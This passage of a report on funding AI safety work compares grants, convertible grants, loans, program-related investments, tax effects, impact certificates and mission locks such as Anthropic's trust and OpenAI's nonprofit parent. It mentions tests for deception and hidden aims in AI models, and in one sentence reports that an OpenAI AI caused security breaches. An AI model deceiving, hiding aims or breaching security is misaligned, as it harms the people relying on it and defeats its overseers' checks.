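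The conflict is sharpest when a company is for sale. Say a fund owns 5% of a company that makes a good test for deception. An AI lab offers $300 million and would keep the test for itself, while another buyer offers $250 million and would go on selling it to everyone. The lab's offer brings the fund $15 million and the other offer $12.5 million. On the usual terms, if the fund is already in profit, $2 million of the difference belongs to its investors and $500,000 to its managers. A manager who preferred the lower offer would be giving away mostly other people's money, and would need their permission. (With 5%, the manager might not be able to decide the sale anyway.)

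Mission-driven investors can give that permission in advance. McCormick says all of the Halcyon fund's investors are strongly committed to its mission, though they still hope for a return. Writing the permission into the fund's agreement would be more reliable than depending on a shared outlook. Halcyon can also use its nonprofit to pay for work that its fund couldn't justify. Macroscopic has even more freedom because it is a nonprofit investing its own money, so it has no outside investors to repay and can accept a loss that serves its purpose.

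## Financing that combines features of grants and equity

Halcyon and Macroscopic can choose between a grant and an investment once they know what kind of organisation they are funding, but some teams don't yet know whether they will become a company or a nonprofit. Suppose four researchers have a promising method for finding hidden aims in AI models and need $500,000 to spend six months finding out whether anybody will buy it. If they take a grant and then found a valuable company, the donor gets nothing back. If they sell shares instead, they have to start a company before they know whether they want one, and the shares will be worthless if they end up as a nonprofit.

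Several kinds of financing fall between grants and equity. To compare them, suppose there is a 30% chance that the team founds a company, a 40% chance that it founds a nonprofit, and a 30% chance that the idea fails. One in ten such companies later sells for $400 million, after dilution has halved the early stakes. The rest return nothing to shareholders.

### Seven ways to pay for six months of work

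The table shows what a donor who provides $500,000 gets back on average.

| Instrument | Company | Nonprofit | Failure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recoverable grant | $500,000 | 0 | 0 | $150,000 |
| Convertible grant, $10 million cap | $1 million | 0 | 0 | $300,000 |
| Interest-free loan | $500,000 | $500,000 | 0 | $350,000 |
| Guarantee of a bank loan | keeps $500,000 | keeps $500,000 | 0 | $350,000, plus investment income |
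| Concessionary equity, $5 million cap | $2 million | 0 | 0 | $600,000 |
| Market-rate equity, $4 million cap | $2.5 million | 0 | 0 | $750,000 |

With a grant, the donor pays at the start, usually through a fiscal sponsor (a charity that receives money for a project that lacks charitable status). Grants suit work that will never have customers.

The team repays a recoverable grant only if an agreed event happens, such as raising $3 million from investors. In the example, the company would repay the $500,000 after about a year, and the nonprofit would owe nothing. The donor avoids giving money to the owners of a successful company, and nobody has to agree on what the company is worth. But investors may object to a sixth of their money going to an earlier funder, so the repayment might come from later sales instead.

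A convertible grant turns into shares if the team founds a company. For example, a $500,000 grant that converts at a $10 million valuation cap buys 5% of the company. If later dilution cuts that stake to 2.5%, the donor would receive $10 million from a $400 million sale. The company keeps all its cash while it is young, but the donor may wait eight years or more for a return.

A loan at little or no interest must still be repaid on a fixed date, here after five years. This suits an organisation that knows it will receive money, such as a testing firm whose customers pay late, but it is a poor way to fund exploratory work. The nonprofit in the example would have to repay the loan from other donors' grants, so AI safety as a whole would gain nothing from the repayment.

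With a guarantee, a bank lends the money and the donor promises to repay the bank if the team can't. The donor pays nothing at the start and can keep the $500,000 invested in the meantime. With a 30% risk of default, the donor's expected cost is $150,000. For a firm with signed contracts and a 5% risk, it would be $25,000, so a guarantee is most useful for a borrower who is safer than the bank believes.

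The options in the last two rows require the recipient to be a company from the beginning. An investor who wants an expected return of 1.5 times the investment needs 12.5% of this company, which means a $4 million cap. A donor who accepts a $5 million cap gets 10% and gives up $150,000 of expected return. Brest and Born, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, regard a sacrifice like this as effectively a grant.

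A high enough discount rate reverses the order. At a safety discount rate of 20%, the recoverable grant's $150,000 after one year is worth $125,000 today, while the convertible grant's $300,000 after eight years is worth only $70,000. At 5%, the recoverable grant is worth $143,000 and the convertible grant $203,000. A donor who expects transformative AI around 2030 should therefore ask for repayment rather than shares, if the company can afford it.

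### Hobbhahn's exploration period

In *The case for AGI safety products*, Marius Hobbhahn proposes that philanthropists or profit-seeking funders pay for six months in which researchers find out whether their work could be a product. If they decide it could, they would start a public benefit corporation, and the funding would retroactively become equity. Otherwise, they would start a nonprofit, and the funding would become a donation.

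Hobbhahn names def/acc, 5050, Catalyze Impact and Seldon Lab as programmes that are almost like this. They mostly resemble it in letting people explore.

The proposal's main advantage is that it protects the founders' choice between a company and a nonprofit. An investor with market-rate equity gets $2.5 million on average if the team founds a company and nothing if it founds a nonprofit, so the investor has a reason to push for a company even if customers want only the part of the product that does nothing for safety. A convertible grant gives the funder a smaller gain from a company, and if the team decides against one, nobody has to close a company or explain a loss. No funding agreement can remove the founders' own hopes of getting rich, which also push them toward a company.

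The agreement should specify who decides on the form, at what price the money converts, and what happens if the founders set up a nonprofit that owns a company. It should also cover what happens if an AI lab hires all four researchers after five months. The donor would then have paid a large company's recruitment costs, and could reasonably ask the lab for the money back.

### Program-related investments

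US private foundations, which usually get their money from one family or company, can use most of these instruments. Under the rule in the IRS's *IRC Section 4944(c)*, a foundation generally owes a 10% tax on an investment that jeopardises its charitable purpose. Program-related investments (PRIs) are exempt. The IRS sets three tests for them:

- the primary purpose is charitable
- earning income or a capital gain isn't a significant purpose
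- influencing legislation or elections isn't a purpose

One sign of a profit motive is that people who invest only for profit would probably make the same investment on the same terms. This test is close to a test of additionality. In the crowded $50 million round described earlier, profit-seekers wanted three times as many shares as were on offer, so a foundation would struggle to call its purchase a PRI. An investment in the exploration period would pass more easily, because profit-seekers would demand a $4 million cap, while the donor accepts $10 million. The ban on influencing legislation could also be a problem, since a testing company may want to lobby for a law that makes its tests compulsory.

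The final rules, published in the Federal Register (2016), contain an example that would suit a safety startup well. A drug company could develop a vaccine for a disease that mainly affects poor people in developing countries, but the expected return is too low. A foundation buys shares in a subsidiary that will develop it. In exchange, the subsidiary must sell the vaccine to those people at a price they can afford, though it can charge everybody else the market price. It must also publish its research promptly, but may protect its patents first. A foundation could similarly ask the four researchers to publish their method and give independent safety researchers cheap access, while letting them charge banks full price.

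A PRI can also offer the chance of a high return. In another example, a foundation buys shares in a recycling business on the same terms as the few investors who already support it for environmental reasons. The shares could earn a lot, but their expected return is too low to attract enough ordinary investors. The Treasury also notes that a foundation can help prove its charitable motive by agreeing at the outset when it will exit the investment. A safety funder might promise to sell its shares once ordinary investors are willing to fund the research without its help.

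The company receiving a PRI doesn't have to be a benefit corporation, and foundations don't need the IRS's approval in advance, though some ask for a ruling anyway. In *Private Letter Ruling 201821005* (2018), the IRS agreed that a foundation's loans to organisations helping underserved children, including for-profit organisations, were PRIs, even though the foundation might forgive the loans or ask for only part of the money back. Such loans are very close to recoverable grants, but other foundations can't rely on a private ruling.

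Investing through a venture fund is harder for a foundation. Most venture funds are partnerships, and the Treasury warns that the IRS counts a partnership's activities as the foundation's own when deciding whether the foundation still qualifies for its tax exemption. Buying shares directly from a startup avoids this problem.

*Legal Explanation of Program-Related Investments*, by Adler & Colvin, a law firm for nonprofits, explains that the law treats PRIs more like grants than like ordinary investments. A PRI therefore counts towards the roughly 5% of assets that a foundation must pay out each year. When the foundation gets the principal back, it must add that amount to what it pays out, so the law requires some recycling of the money.

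### Duties when the recipient is a company

Under US law, a private foundation that gives a company a grant or a program-related investment (PRI) must exercise "expenditure responsibility". It has to investigate the company beforehand, sign an agreement that limits the money to charitable uses, collect regular reports and tell the IRS how the company spent the money. This is manageable for a six-month project, but if the foundation holds a stake for ten years, the paperwork can last much longer than the research.

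A foundation can also face a tax if a company changes direction. If a PRI stops serving a charitable purpose because of a critical change in circumstances, the foundation has 30 days after finding out before the tax on jeopardising investments can apply. That is very little time to sell shares in a private company, so a foundation would do well to negotiate a right to sell them back.

The charity that runs a donor-advised fund owns the money, and the donor only recommends how to use it. The charity can hold private shares, but it must pay a tax if it grants money from the fund to individuals, and it has similar duties to supervise grants to companies. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* observes that most donor-advised funds only support established charities. Manifund, which runs such a fund, considers investments and loans a better way to support companies. A donor with money in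 an ordinary donor-advised fund can still pay for the exploration period through a fiscal sponsor, but probably as a plain grant.

### Grant and equity after tax

Americans can deduct gifts to charity because they get nothing of value in return. They can't deduct money spent on shares, because they get an asset for it, or a gift to a company, because a company isn't a charity. Convertible grants are awkward for individuals because the tax rules generally allow no deduction while there is a real chance that the money won't end up as a gift. Foundations avoid this problem because their donors took the deduction when they gave the foundation the money.

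The break-even formula in an earlier section assumed that the money was already in a foundation, but for someone giving out of income, the charitable deduction makes a large difference. Since the start of 2026, each dollar of deductions has saved people in the top tax bracket at most 35 cents in federal income tax, so a $500,000 grant can cost them as little as $325,000. At that cost, they could buy only $325,000 of shares.

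If the shares return 1.5 times the money after eight years, tax-free, as US law often allows for small companies' shares, the donor receives $487,500 and, with another deduction, can make a grant of $750,000. At a safety discount rate of 20%, that is worth about $174,000 of grants today. The company must therefore do $326,000 worth of good directly with the donor's $325,000. This means that, after tax, an investment has to do about as much direct good per dollar as a grant, up from 65% as much before tax.

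The difference is even larger for an early employee of an AI company who paid almost nothing for their shares, and many future donors own shares like these. Selling $500,000 of shares would leave the employee about $381,000 after capital gains tax at 23.8%. Giving the shares to charity avoids that tax and saves $175,000 of income tax, so the gift costs the employee $206,000. An investment that cost the employee the same amount would have to do almost twice as much good per dollar as the grant.

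Donors can avoid the penalty by giving the money or shares to a charity that invests in startups. The charity then has the whole $500,000 to invest, and the threshold goes back to 65%, but the donor gives up any claim to the profit.

British tax law favours grants much less. A donor who pays the top tax rate of 45% can give £500,000 through Gift Aid at a cost of £275,000. The Enterprise Investment Scheme refunds 30% of the price of new shares in a qualifying small company, so £500,000 of shares costs £350,000. A related scheme for the youngest companies refunds 50%, up to a limit, which makes their shares slightly cheaper than a gift. Both schemes require shares that are fully at risk, so a convertible grant probably wouldn't qualify. British charities can also make social investments, which combine a charitable purpose with a possible return, if the trustees are satisfied that the investment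 is in the charity's interests.

### Paying for results

The instruments above all pay for work before anyone knows how it will turn out. With a purchase commitment, by contrast, a donor promises to buy something that doesn't exist yet, at a fixed price, if it meets a fixed standard. For example, donors could promise to buy 20 tests of frontier models at $100,000 each, but only if the team's method finds 90% of the hidden aims that an independent laboratory has planted in trial models. The team can show this promise to an investor or a bank as a reason to finance the first six months of work.

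Much AI safety research has no buyer. Donors can provide one through a purchase commitment, a promise to pay for a product that meets a set standard, as they have done for vaccines. The standard is hard to write. If it tested only whether a method finds aims that researchers planted in a model, donors would have to pay for the method even if it missed aims that arise naturally in training. No AI safety funder seems to have published such a commitment so far.

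Prizes are more common. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced a prize of $5–20 million for starting inspections in which frontier AI labs examine each other's security under independent supervision. According to Manifund, Jaan Tallinn will contribute at least $5 million, plus one dollar for every two from other funders, up to another $5 million. The prize can therefore reach $20 million only if other funders add $10 million. The fund will also consider grants for planned inspections, so that applicants who can't afford to work unpaid can take part.

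### Impact certificates

An impact certificate is a tradable claim to part of the credit for the good a project does. It works like a prize, except that investors can fund the project early and receive a share of the payment if it succeeds. In an example from Manifund, an investor buys half of a project's certificates for $3,000. The project succeeds, and a foundation decides that it did $18,000 worth of good and buys all the certificates for that amount. The investor receives $9,000 but, for legal reasons, can use the $6,000 profit only for donations to charity. If the four researchers founded a nonprofit, certificates would let an early backer gain from their success even though a nonprofit has no shares.

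Supporters hope this will improve funding decisions as well as provide money. The final buyer only has to recognise what worked, which is easier than predicting what will work, and the investors who make those predictions risk their own money.

The first trial gave little support to this. Alexander's *Impact Market Mini-Grants Results* (2023) reports that investors put $33,220 into 18 projects, mostly about forecasting. Five judges later valued the projects at $21,125 in total, and only one made its investors a profit. The organisers then raised their offers for two projects they especially liked, which brought the total to about $31,000 and the number of profitable projects to three. The best investment was $300 for all the certificates of a university course on rationality, which the judges valued at $7,500. The investor received the whole gain because the teacher had kept no certificates.

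Scott Alexander, who organised the trial with the prediction market company Manifold, gave it four out of ten. The mechanics had worked, but the investors had put the most money, $8,000, into a project that the judges didn't much want. They had also passed over a news site that the judges valued at $6,000, because its founder was asking for a valuation of $20,000. Another weakness was that the judges had to predict the future of one unfinished project, just as ordinary grantmakers would. One judge valued it at $50,000, but the median valuation was $1,000.

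Later rounds had trouble finding investors. Manifund (2024) reviewed three of them. In the largest, applicants rejected by Alexander's ordinary grant programme, which had given $1.35 million to 33 projects, could sell certificates. Investors funded 12 of the rejected projects for about $50,000 in total. Volunteers, most of whom had $500 of a donor's money to spend, helped allocate about $17,000. In another round, the best projects had received no money in advance, so a simple prize would have worked just as well. Nobody wanted to invest in an essay contest. Manifund concluded that it still hadn't found a use for certificates that improved funding decisions.

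These trials were tiny, and in the largest round investors could only give their profits to charity, so they don't show how investors would behave if a large funder promised to spend $50 million on certificates. More money would also worsen another problem, which is that a certificate can't be worth less than zero, however much harm a project does. Say a project costs $100,000 and has an even chance of doing $1 million of good or $2 million of harm. On average it does $500,000 of harm, but its certificates are worth $500,000 on average, so investors would want to fund it. Buyers could refuse to pay for any project that looked too dangerous at the start, but then they would still have to judge the risks in advance.

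Two AI safety funders use a simpler version without investors or anything to trade. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives about 40 people budgets of roughly $400,000–500,000 each for fast grants, and replenishes the budgets when it settles those grants in a later round. Lightcone Commons likewise refills its direct grantors' budgets from whatever the next round allocates to the projects they funded. People who spot good projects early therefore have more to spend.

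### What AI safety funders offer

The Survival and Flourishing Fund is unusually flexible towards companies. They can apply alongside charities, and the fund decides case by case whether to offer an investment or a non-dilutive grant, which takes no shares. It already had a separate application form for such grants in 2024, according to its *SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2024). Companies outside the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia may have to make stricter commitments, for example to open-source development, so that the spending counts as responsible under US charity law. But a company must already exist when it applies, which excludes the four researchers.

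Researchers could apply to Coefficient Giving instead. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions* for founders, it offers $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea over 9 to 18 months, before the team has set up a legal entity. A team that makes quick progress can ask for $2–20 million after only three months. Coefficient will consider a for-profit later if it is a public benefit corporation, and can pass promising companies on to investors who care about safety. This gives researchers most of what Hobbhahn wants for them, but the published terms don't include converting the funding into shares.

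Halcyon offers grants and equity separately. If its career grant to Rune Kvist had been convertible, the grant would have earned a stake in AI Underwriting Company, as the later investment by Halcyon's fund did. The Foresight Institute, which supports research on promising technologies, also gives grants to companies. Its *Secure AI Grant* pays out about $5 million a year, and longer projects are sometimes paid in instalments.

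### Negotiating costs and gifts to owners

Mixed instruments take more work than a plain grant or a SAFE. Coefficient Giving expects funding for-profits to add some complexity and time. When it was called Open Philanthropy, it was willing to consider restricted grants for projects inside companies but expected to make few, for logistical reasons.

If a convertible grant requires $20,000 in legal fees and delays the project by two months, the delay costs about another $15,000 at a safety discount rate of 20%. The total of $35,000 is half of the $70,000 that the right to shares is worth today. For a $100,000 grant with the same legal fees, the costs would be $23,000 and the benefit $14,000, so a plain grant would be better. A standard contract would remove most of the legal fees, as the SAFE did for seed investments, but someone has to pay to draft it.

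Another objection is that charitable money can make private owners rich. At a $10 million cap, the donor gets $10 million from a $400 million sale, whereas an investor on market terms would have got $25 million. The other $15 million goes to the founders and other shareholders. They would have kept all $25 million if the donor had made a plain grant, so a convertible grant is an improvement in this respect. US law also accepts some private benefit if it is incidental to the charitable purpose, as it is in most of the Treasury's examples.

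Whether the subsidy is worth paying depends on what the owners would have done without it. The Foresight Institute tells companies applying for its grants to be ready to explain why they need grant money. Four researchers with no customers and no company have a good explanation, but a startup that already has offers from investors would find it much harder to give one.

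## Legal and contractual protection of a company's mission

If the four researchers start a company, whoever funded their first six months will soon be one shareholder among many. Suppose a donor holds 10% before the first priced round and buys no more shares. If the company sells 20% of itself in each of three rounds, the donor will be left with about 5%.

| | Before round 1 | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
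|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 80% | 64% | 51.2% | 41.0% |
| Staff | 10% | 8% | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| Donor | 10% | 8% | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| Later investors | 0% | 20% | 36% | 48.8% |

The founders lose their majority in the third round without selling any shares. The later investors need only a little over 1% more of the votes to win an ordinary shareholder vote. Their contracts often give them further powers, such as a veto over new financing or a drag-along right, which lets an agreed majority force the other shareholders to join a sale.

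These investors may also want the company to pursue different goals. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Brest and Born say the danger of mission drift is greatest when an enterprise grows and takes on investors who don't care about its social aims. They suggest protecting the mission through contracts, suitable corporate forms and the continuing influence of socially motivated investors. By the third round, the donor in the example has little of that influence left.

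Now a large AI lab offers $500 million for the company, which would be worth about $300 million if it stayed independent. The lab wants the team to work on improving the lab's models and would end the research on hidden aims. If all shares rank equally, the later investors would get $244 million, the four founders $205 million and the donor $25.6 million. A mission lock, a device that makes it hard to abandon the company's purpose, stops this sale only if somebody has both the power and a reason to refuse it.

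| Lock | Who can enforce it, and against whom | How it can be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation status | Shareholders with a large enough stake, against the directors | A charter amendment or a merger |
| Nonprofit parent | The parent's board, against the company's directors; a state attorney general, against the parent | The parent sells or signs away its control |
| Veto share | Its holder, against the company | The holder agrees, or the share expires |
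| Purpose trust | The trustees, through the directors they elect; people named in the trust agreement, against the trustees | Whatever the trust agreement allows |
| Side letter | The investor who signed it, against the company | The investor agrees, or the letter expires |
| Cap on returns | Whoever is entitled to the surplus, against the investors | Both sides renegotiate |

### Public benefit corporations

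Most venture-backed American startups incorporate in Delaware. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. At least every two years, the company must report to shareholders on how well it has promoted that benefit. The board sets the objectives and decides how to measure progress toward them. The company need not publish the report or have a third party verify it unless its charter or bylaws require it.

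A commenter on *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups* advised every purpose-driven company to take this form from the start, so that investors know what they are joining. The commenter also warned against confusing it with B Corp status, a voluntary private certification that is probably a poor use of a startup's time.

PBC status matters most when someone wants to buy the company. Directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware company must seek the best value reasonably available for its shareholders, a rule called Revlon after a 1986 case. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis says Elon Musk's 2022 offer for Twitter was so high that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong owner.

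On July 29, 2026, Delaware's Court of Chancery ruled for the first time on the duties of PBC directors. It held that they don't have to pursue only the highest price. Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026) explains that doing so would be inconsistent with their duty to balance. The directors in the example could therefore turn down the $500 million.

The directors could also accept it. They are legally protected if their decision is informed and disinterested and isn't one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Many sensible people would approve a decision that gave shareholders an extra $200 million.

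*Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco) describes the case, in which a private PBC raised money from two existing investors through convertible debt. Converting the debt would raise their stake from about 25% of the company to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued, and the court dismissed their claims. The ruling lets directors protect a mission, but it is also a warning to mission-driven investors because it protected directors who had given up control of the company. The shareholders had complained mainly about the search for a better price, so the court didn't have to decide when directors have neglected a public benefit.

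The public can't bring such a case. Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares may sue over the balancing duty. The donor in the example still qualifies after three rounds, but a fund that bought 1% would need other shareholders to join it from the beginning, and an investor whose SAFE hasn't converted can't sue because they own no shares. In a listed company, the threshold is 2% or $2 million of shares, whichever is less. At the November 20 closing price of $88.91 (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), $2 million is about 22,500 Anthropic shares, whereas 2% of the company would cost nearly $30 billion.

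PBC status is also easy to drop. Delaware repealed its two-thirds vote requirement in 2020, so the board and an ordinary majority of shareholders can now remove the status by amending the charter. A startup can write the two-thirds rule back into its own charter. The founders in the example could then block the change alone with their 41%, provided the rule also covers mergers. But the rule wouldn't help if the founders themselves wanted to sell.

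### OpenAI's nonprofit parent

A nonprofit parent has the votes or special rights to choose the company's directors, and it has no owners who would profit from a sale, so it can refuse the $500 million offer. It might still be tempted to accept, because its share of the price would pay for other charitable work. State attorneys general supervise charities and can object if one sells control too cheaply or abandons its purpose, but ordinary donors usually can't.

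OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a commercial subsidiary in 2019. The subsidiary's first investors could earn at most 100 times their money, with any surplus going to the nonprofit, whose board controlled both organizations. On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that Altman returned four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had dismissed him left. The board had the legal right to remove Altman but could not make the staff stay, and without them it would have had little left to control.

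In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation and renamed the parent the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation received about 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft, but kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Its control depends on that right rather than on the size of its stake, so selling more shares doesn't automatically weaken it.

OpenAI's restructuring removed the caps on returns and gave investors ordinary equity. The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained several commitments in exchange for not opposing the plan. On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the Foundation can also stop the release of a model. These terms are stricter than PBC law, which requires directors only to balance the mission against shareholders'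 and other interests, and the two attorneys general have an interest in making sure OpenAI keeps them.

Nearly the same people sat on both boards at the time of the change, which was the design's weak point because the Foundation's directors would often have been judging their own decisions. OpenAI promised to make the boards somewhat more separate within a year, but a startup that copies the design would do better to have mostly different people on the two boards from the start.

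### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

A purpose trust serves a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries. Anthropic's trust holds a single Class T share, which pays nothing but lets the trustees elect a majority of the company's directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the arrangements are meant to prevent trustees from having a financial interest in the company. Sitting trustees choose new ones for one-year terms that can be renewed without limit.

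Anthropic announced in April 2026 that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority of its board, more than two years after the trust was created. One of these directors resigned in May, and *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the seat was still empty in early October. This left three directors on each side, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The trust lacked a majority because the trustees hadn't filled the vacancy, although nobody had amended or challenged the mission lock.

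Anthropic's IPO added a second protection. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single Class F share, held by a company belonging to the seven co-founders, with 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no claim on profits. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) adds that new stock can't dilute the share, and that it lapses once the number of founders in that company has been below three for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date.

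Anthropic's large investors have less say in the company than their stakes would usually give them. By Zinner's account, Amazon owned 14.6% and Google 13.4% after the offering, before the underwriters took up extra shares, but this stock carries no general voting rights. Suppliers do have separate contractual rights, for instance over when Anthropic can draw on their financing. A startup could copy this simple protection by selling nonvoting shares, but investors will usually buy them only from a very sought-after company.

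The trust elects four of the seven directors but fully controls only three of those seats. Ortutay reports that the fourth director needs the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. The structure is therefore much stronger against an outside buyer than against the founders. If the founders of a startup with this structure opposed the $500 million offer, their 50.1% would defeat it in the shareholder vote. If they favoured it, their three directors could get it through the board with only the fourth trust-elected director's support.

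*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the S-1 filing also denies the trustees authority over daily management and strategy. If a company slowly moved its staff from safety research to more profitable work, the trustees could advise against it or replace directors, but they couldn't order the research to continue.

It is harder to tell how the trust itself could be undone. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who had worked on the trust, explains that a supermajority of shareholders could amend it without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would grow over time. The lawyers called this a failsafe for shareholders. A later critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objects that such a power could make the trust ineffective. It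 also quotes the lawyers as saying that the company and some long-standing shareholders can enforce the trust agreement. This gives no role to members of the public who worry about AI risk.

Just before Anthropic's IPO, loops found no shareholder override in the company's charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees have a special class of stock that votes only on limited matters. The power to overrule the trust is a sensible failsafe if the trustees go badly wrong, but founders and employees also have the most to gain personally from a high share price.

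Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders leave, but thinks it looks more like a good governance body than an AI safety body. At the IPO its four trustees were the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. They may be excellent at spotting a careless board, but it is less clear that they would notice if a safety test had stopped catching deception. A startup with a narrow technical mission would need at least one trustee who could spot such a failure.

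### Veto shares, side letters and caps

A small company can get much of this protection from one veto share, sometimes called a golden share. The company needs the holder's consent for certain acts listed in the charter, such as a sale, a change of purpose or an exclusive licence. If the holder is a nonprofit with no other stake, it gains nothing from the $500 million and can refuse.

A mission-driven fund that held the veto share would face the conflict of interest described earlier. If it also owned the donor's 5.1%, its managers would personally earn about $2 million by not using their veto.

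Investors will want a discount if a veto can effectively block a sale of the company. Suppose they see a one-in-ten chance of a $500 million offer and otherwise expect the company to be worth $300 million. They would value it at $320 million without the veto, and at $300 million with a veto that blocks every such sale. This discount of about 6% is a modest price for keeping the research going, but it could be much larger for a company whose only likely exit is a sale to an AI lab.

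A buyer can also get around a veto by hiring a company's staff and licensing its technology instead of buying the company. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI startup Inflection and paid for a licence to its models. A veto over licences would make such a deal harder, but no mission lock can stop researchers from resigning.

Side letters are private agreements that give one investor additional rights. A donor could use one to get a promise that the company will spend 20% of its budget on safety research, or will publish its test results. The company's other shareholders haven't signed the letter, so the donor can enforce it only against the company. The letter may also expire when the company is listed or sold, which is when the donor needs it most. Even if it remains in force, a court may award only money, and the donor would have to prove that it lost money because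 the company didn't do the research.

A better clause would take effect before a sale, and could require the company to release its tests under an open licence if the buyer won't promise to continue the research. The buyer could still hire the team but wouldn't have exclusive use of its existing tests. The clause would lower the sale price, though probably by less than a veto on the whole sale would.

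Caps on returns do little here. Suppose the three rounds valued the company at $20 million, $60 million and $200 million, and the donor paid $1 million. If the company sells for $500 million, the donor gets 25.6 times the money invested, the first-round investors 16 times, the second-round investors 6.7 times and the third-round investors 2.5 times. A tenfold cap therefore limits only the donor and the first-round investors, who together have 17.9% of the votes. The newest investors still have their full financial incentive to sell. Caps matter more when a company might become worth trillions, which is why OpenAI had one.

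### What impact funds write into their contracts

*Contracts with (Social) Benefits* (Geczy, Jeffers, Musto and Tucker, 2021) examined confidential agreements used by impact funds. It found that most funds wrote social goals into their contracts, through terms on what managers may invest in and how investors can oversee them. However, the funds generally tied managers' pay to financial results alone, as in ordinary private equity.

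Paying a safety fund's managers for impact can reward the wrong investments. If they earned a bonus for each company that sold a test for deception, they would have a reason to back many weak tests. But paying them only for profit gives them a reason to accept the $500 million, and an agreement that restricts only what they may buy doesn't stop them from selling.

### The windfall trust

*There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups* proposes a different kind of trust, which would give people in safety startups a tiny stake in one another's companies. If any company succeeded on a huge scale, every participant could become rich. This is meant to encourage founders to try projects that will probably fail but would matter a great deal if they worked.

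Suppose 50 startups each put 1% of their shares into such a trust, and later funding rounds halve each stake. If one of them sells for $500 million, the trust receives $2.5 million, or $50,000 for each startup. If one becomes worth $1 trillion, each startup's portion of the trust's stake is worth $100 million. The proposal therefore depends on AI creating enormously valuable companies, which its supporters expect.

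A windfall trust would spread some of the risk that founders take, and might make them more willing to help a rival whose method works better. It wouldn't change who votes on a sale. Each of the four founders in the example would get about $51 million from the AI lab, $20 million of which is the premium over the company's value on its own. An uncertain share in 49 other startups is unlikely to make them refuse the sale. The most valuable company in the trust might also be one that had given up safety work for something more profitable, and all the others would then have a financial interest in its success.

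### What a grantmaker controls

A grantmaker has no votes to lose through dilution. If it pays half of a nonprofit's budget, it can withdraw that money at each renewal, however many other funders join later. The donor with equity can't take any money back and has only 5.1% of the votes. But carrying out a threat not to renew may end the research that the funder wants to protect, and the threat stops working once the organisation finds enough money elsewhere.

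Grant restrictions are more precise, since the funder can ask for unspent money back if the organisation abandons the agreed research, but this control ends with the grant. Publicity can have a longer effect, because a grantmaker that explains openly why it stopped funding a team gives other funders a reason to reassess that team. Investors in private companies often sign confidentiality agreements, which can limit what they disclose.

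The AI lab couldn't buy a nonprofit in the usual way, because a nonprofit has no shares and its founders couldn't legally keep the sale price. It could still offer all four researchers large salaries, and a grantmaker has no more power to stop that than a shareholder does. Either funder can require the team to publish its methods as it goes, so that a buyer who closes down the research can't withdraw results that other people already have.

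## Alignment research companies that took venture money

In 2026, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, a startup that studies what happens inside AI models, for more than $5 billion. That is at least ten times the hypothetical offer in the last section. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times. At the time, OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches that summer.

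Goodfire is the best funded of four companies that show what can happen to alignment research on venture money. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, began on grants. Conjecture took investors' money from the start. Elicit came out of a nonprofit called Ought. For each company, a donor would want to know who funded it first, what customers buy, what safety research it has published, how its aims changed, and what a grant the size of its venture investment could have bought. For the last question, we assume that $300,000 pays for one safety researcher for a year, including computing.

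### Goodfire

Eric Ho co-founded RippleMatch, a recruiting company that raised about $80 million, and left in 2023 over concern about catastrophic risk from AI. According to Contrary Research, an investor's research site, Ho argued at the time that startups working on short-term safety problems would be well placed to tackle long-term ones. In June 2024 he started Goodfire with Dan Balsam, RippleMatch's founding engineer, and Tom McGrath, who had co-founded the interpretability team at Google DeepMind.

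A philanthropic career grant from Halcyon helped Ho decide to start Goodfire, and investors have paid for most of the company's work since. Lightspeed led its $7 million seed round in August 2024, and Menlo Ventures led a $50 million round in April 2025, in which Anthropic took part. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced another $150 million in February 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. The three rounds total $207 million, enough for 690 researcher-years.

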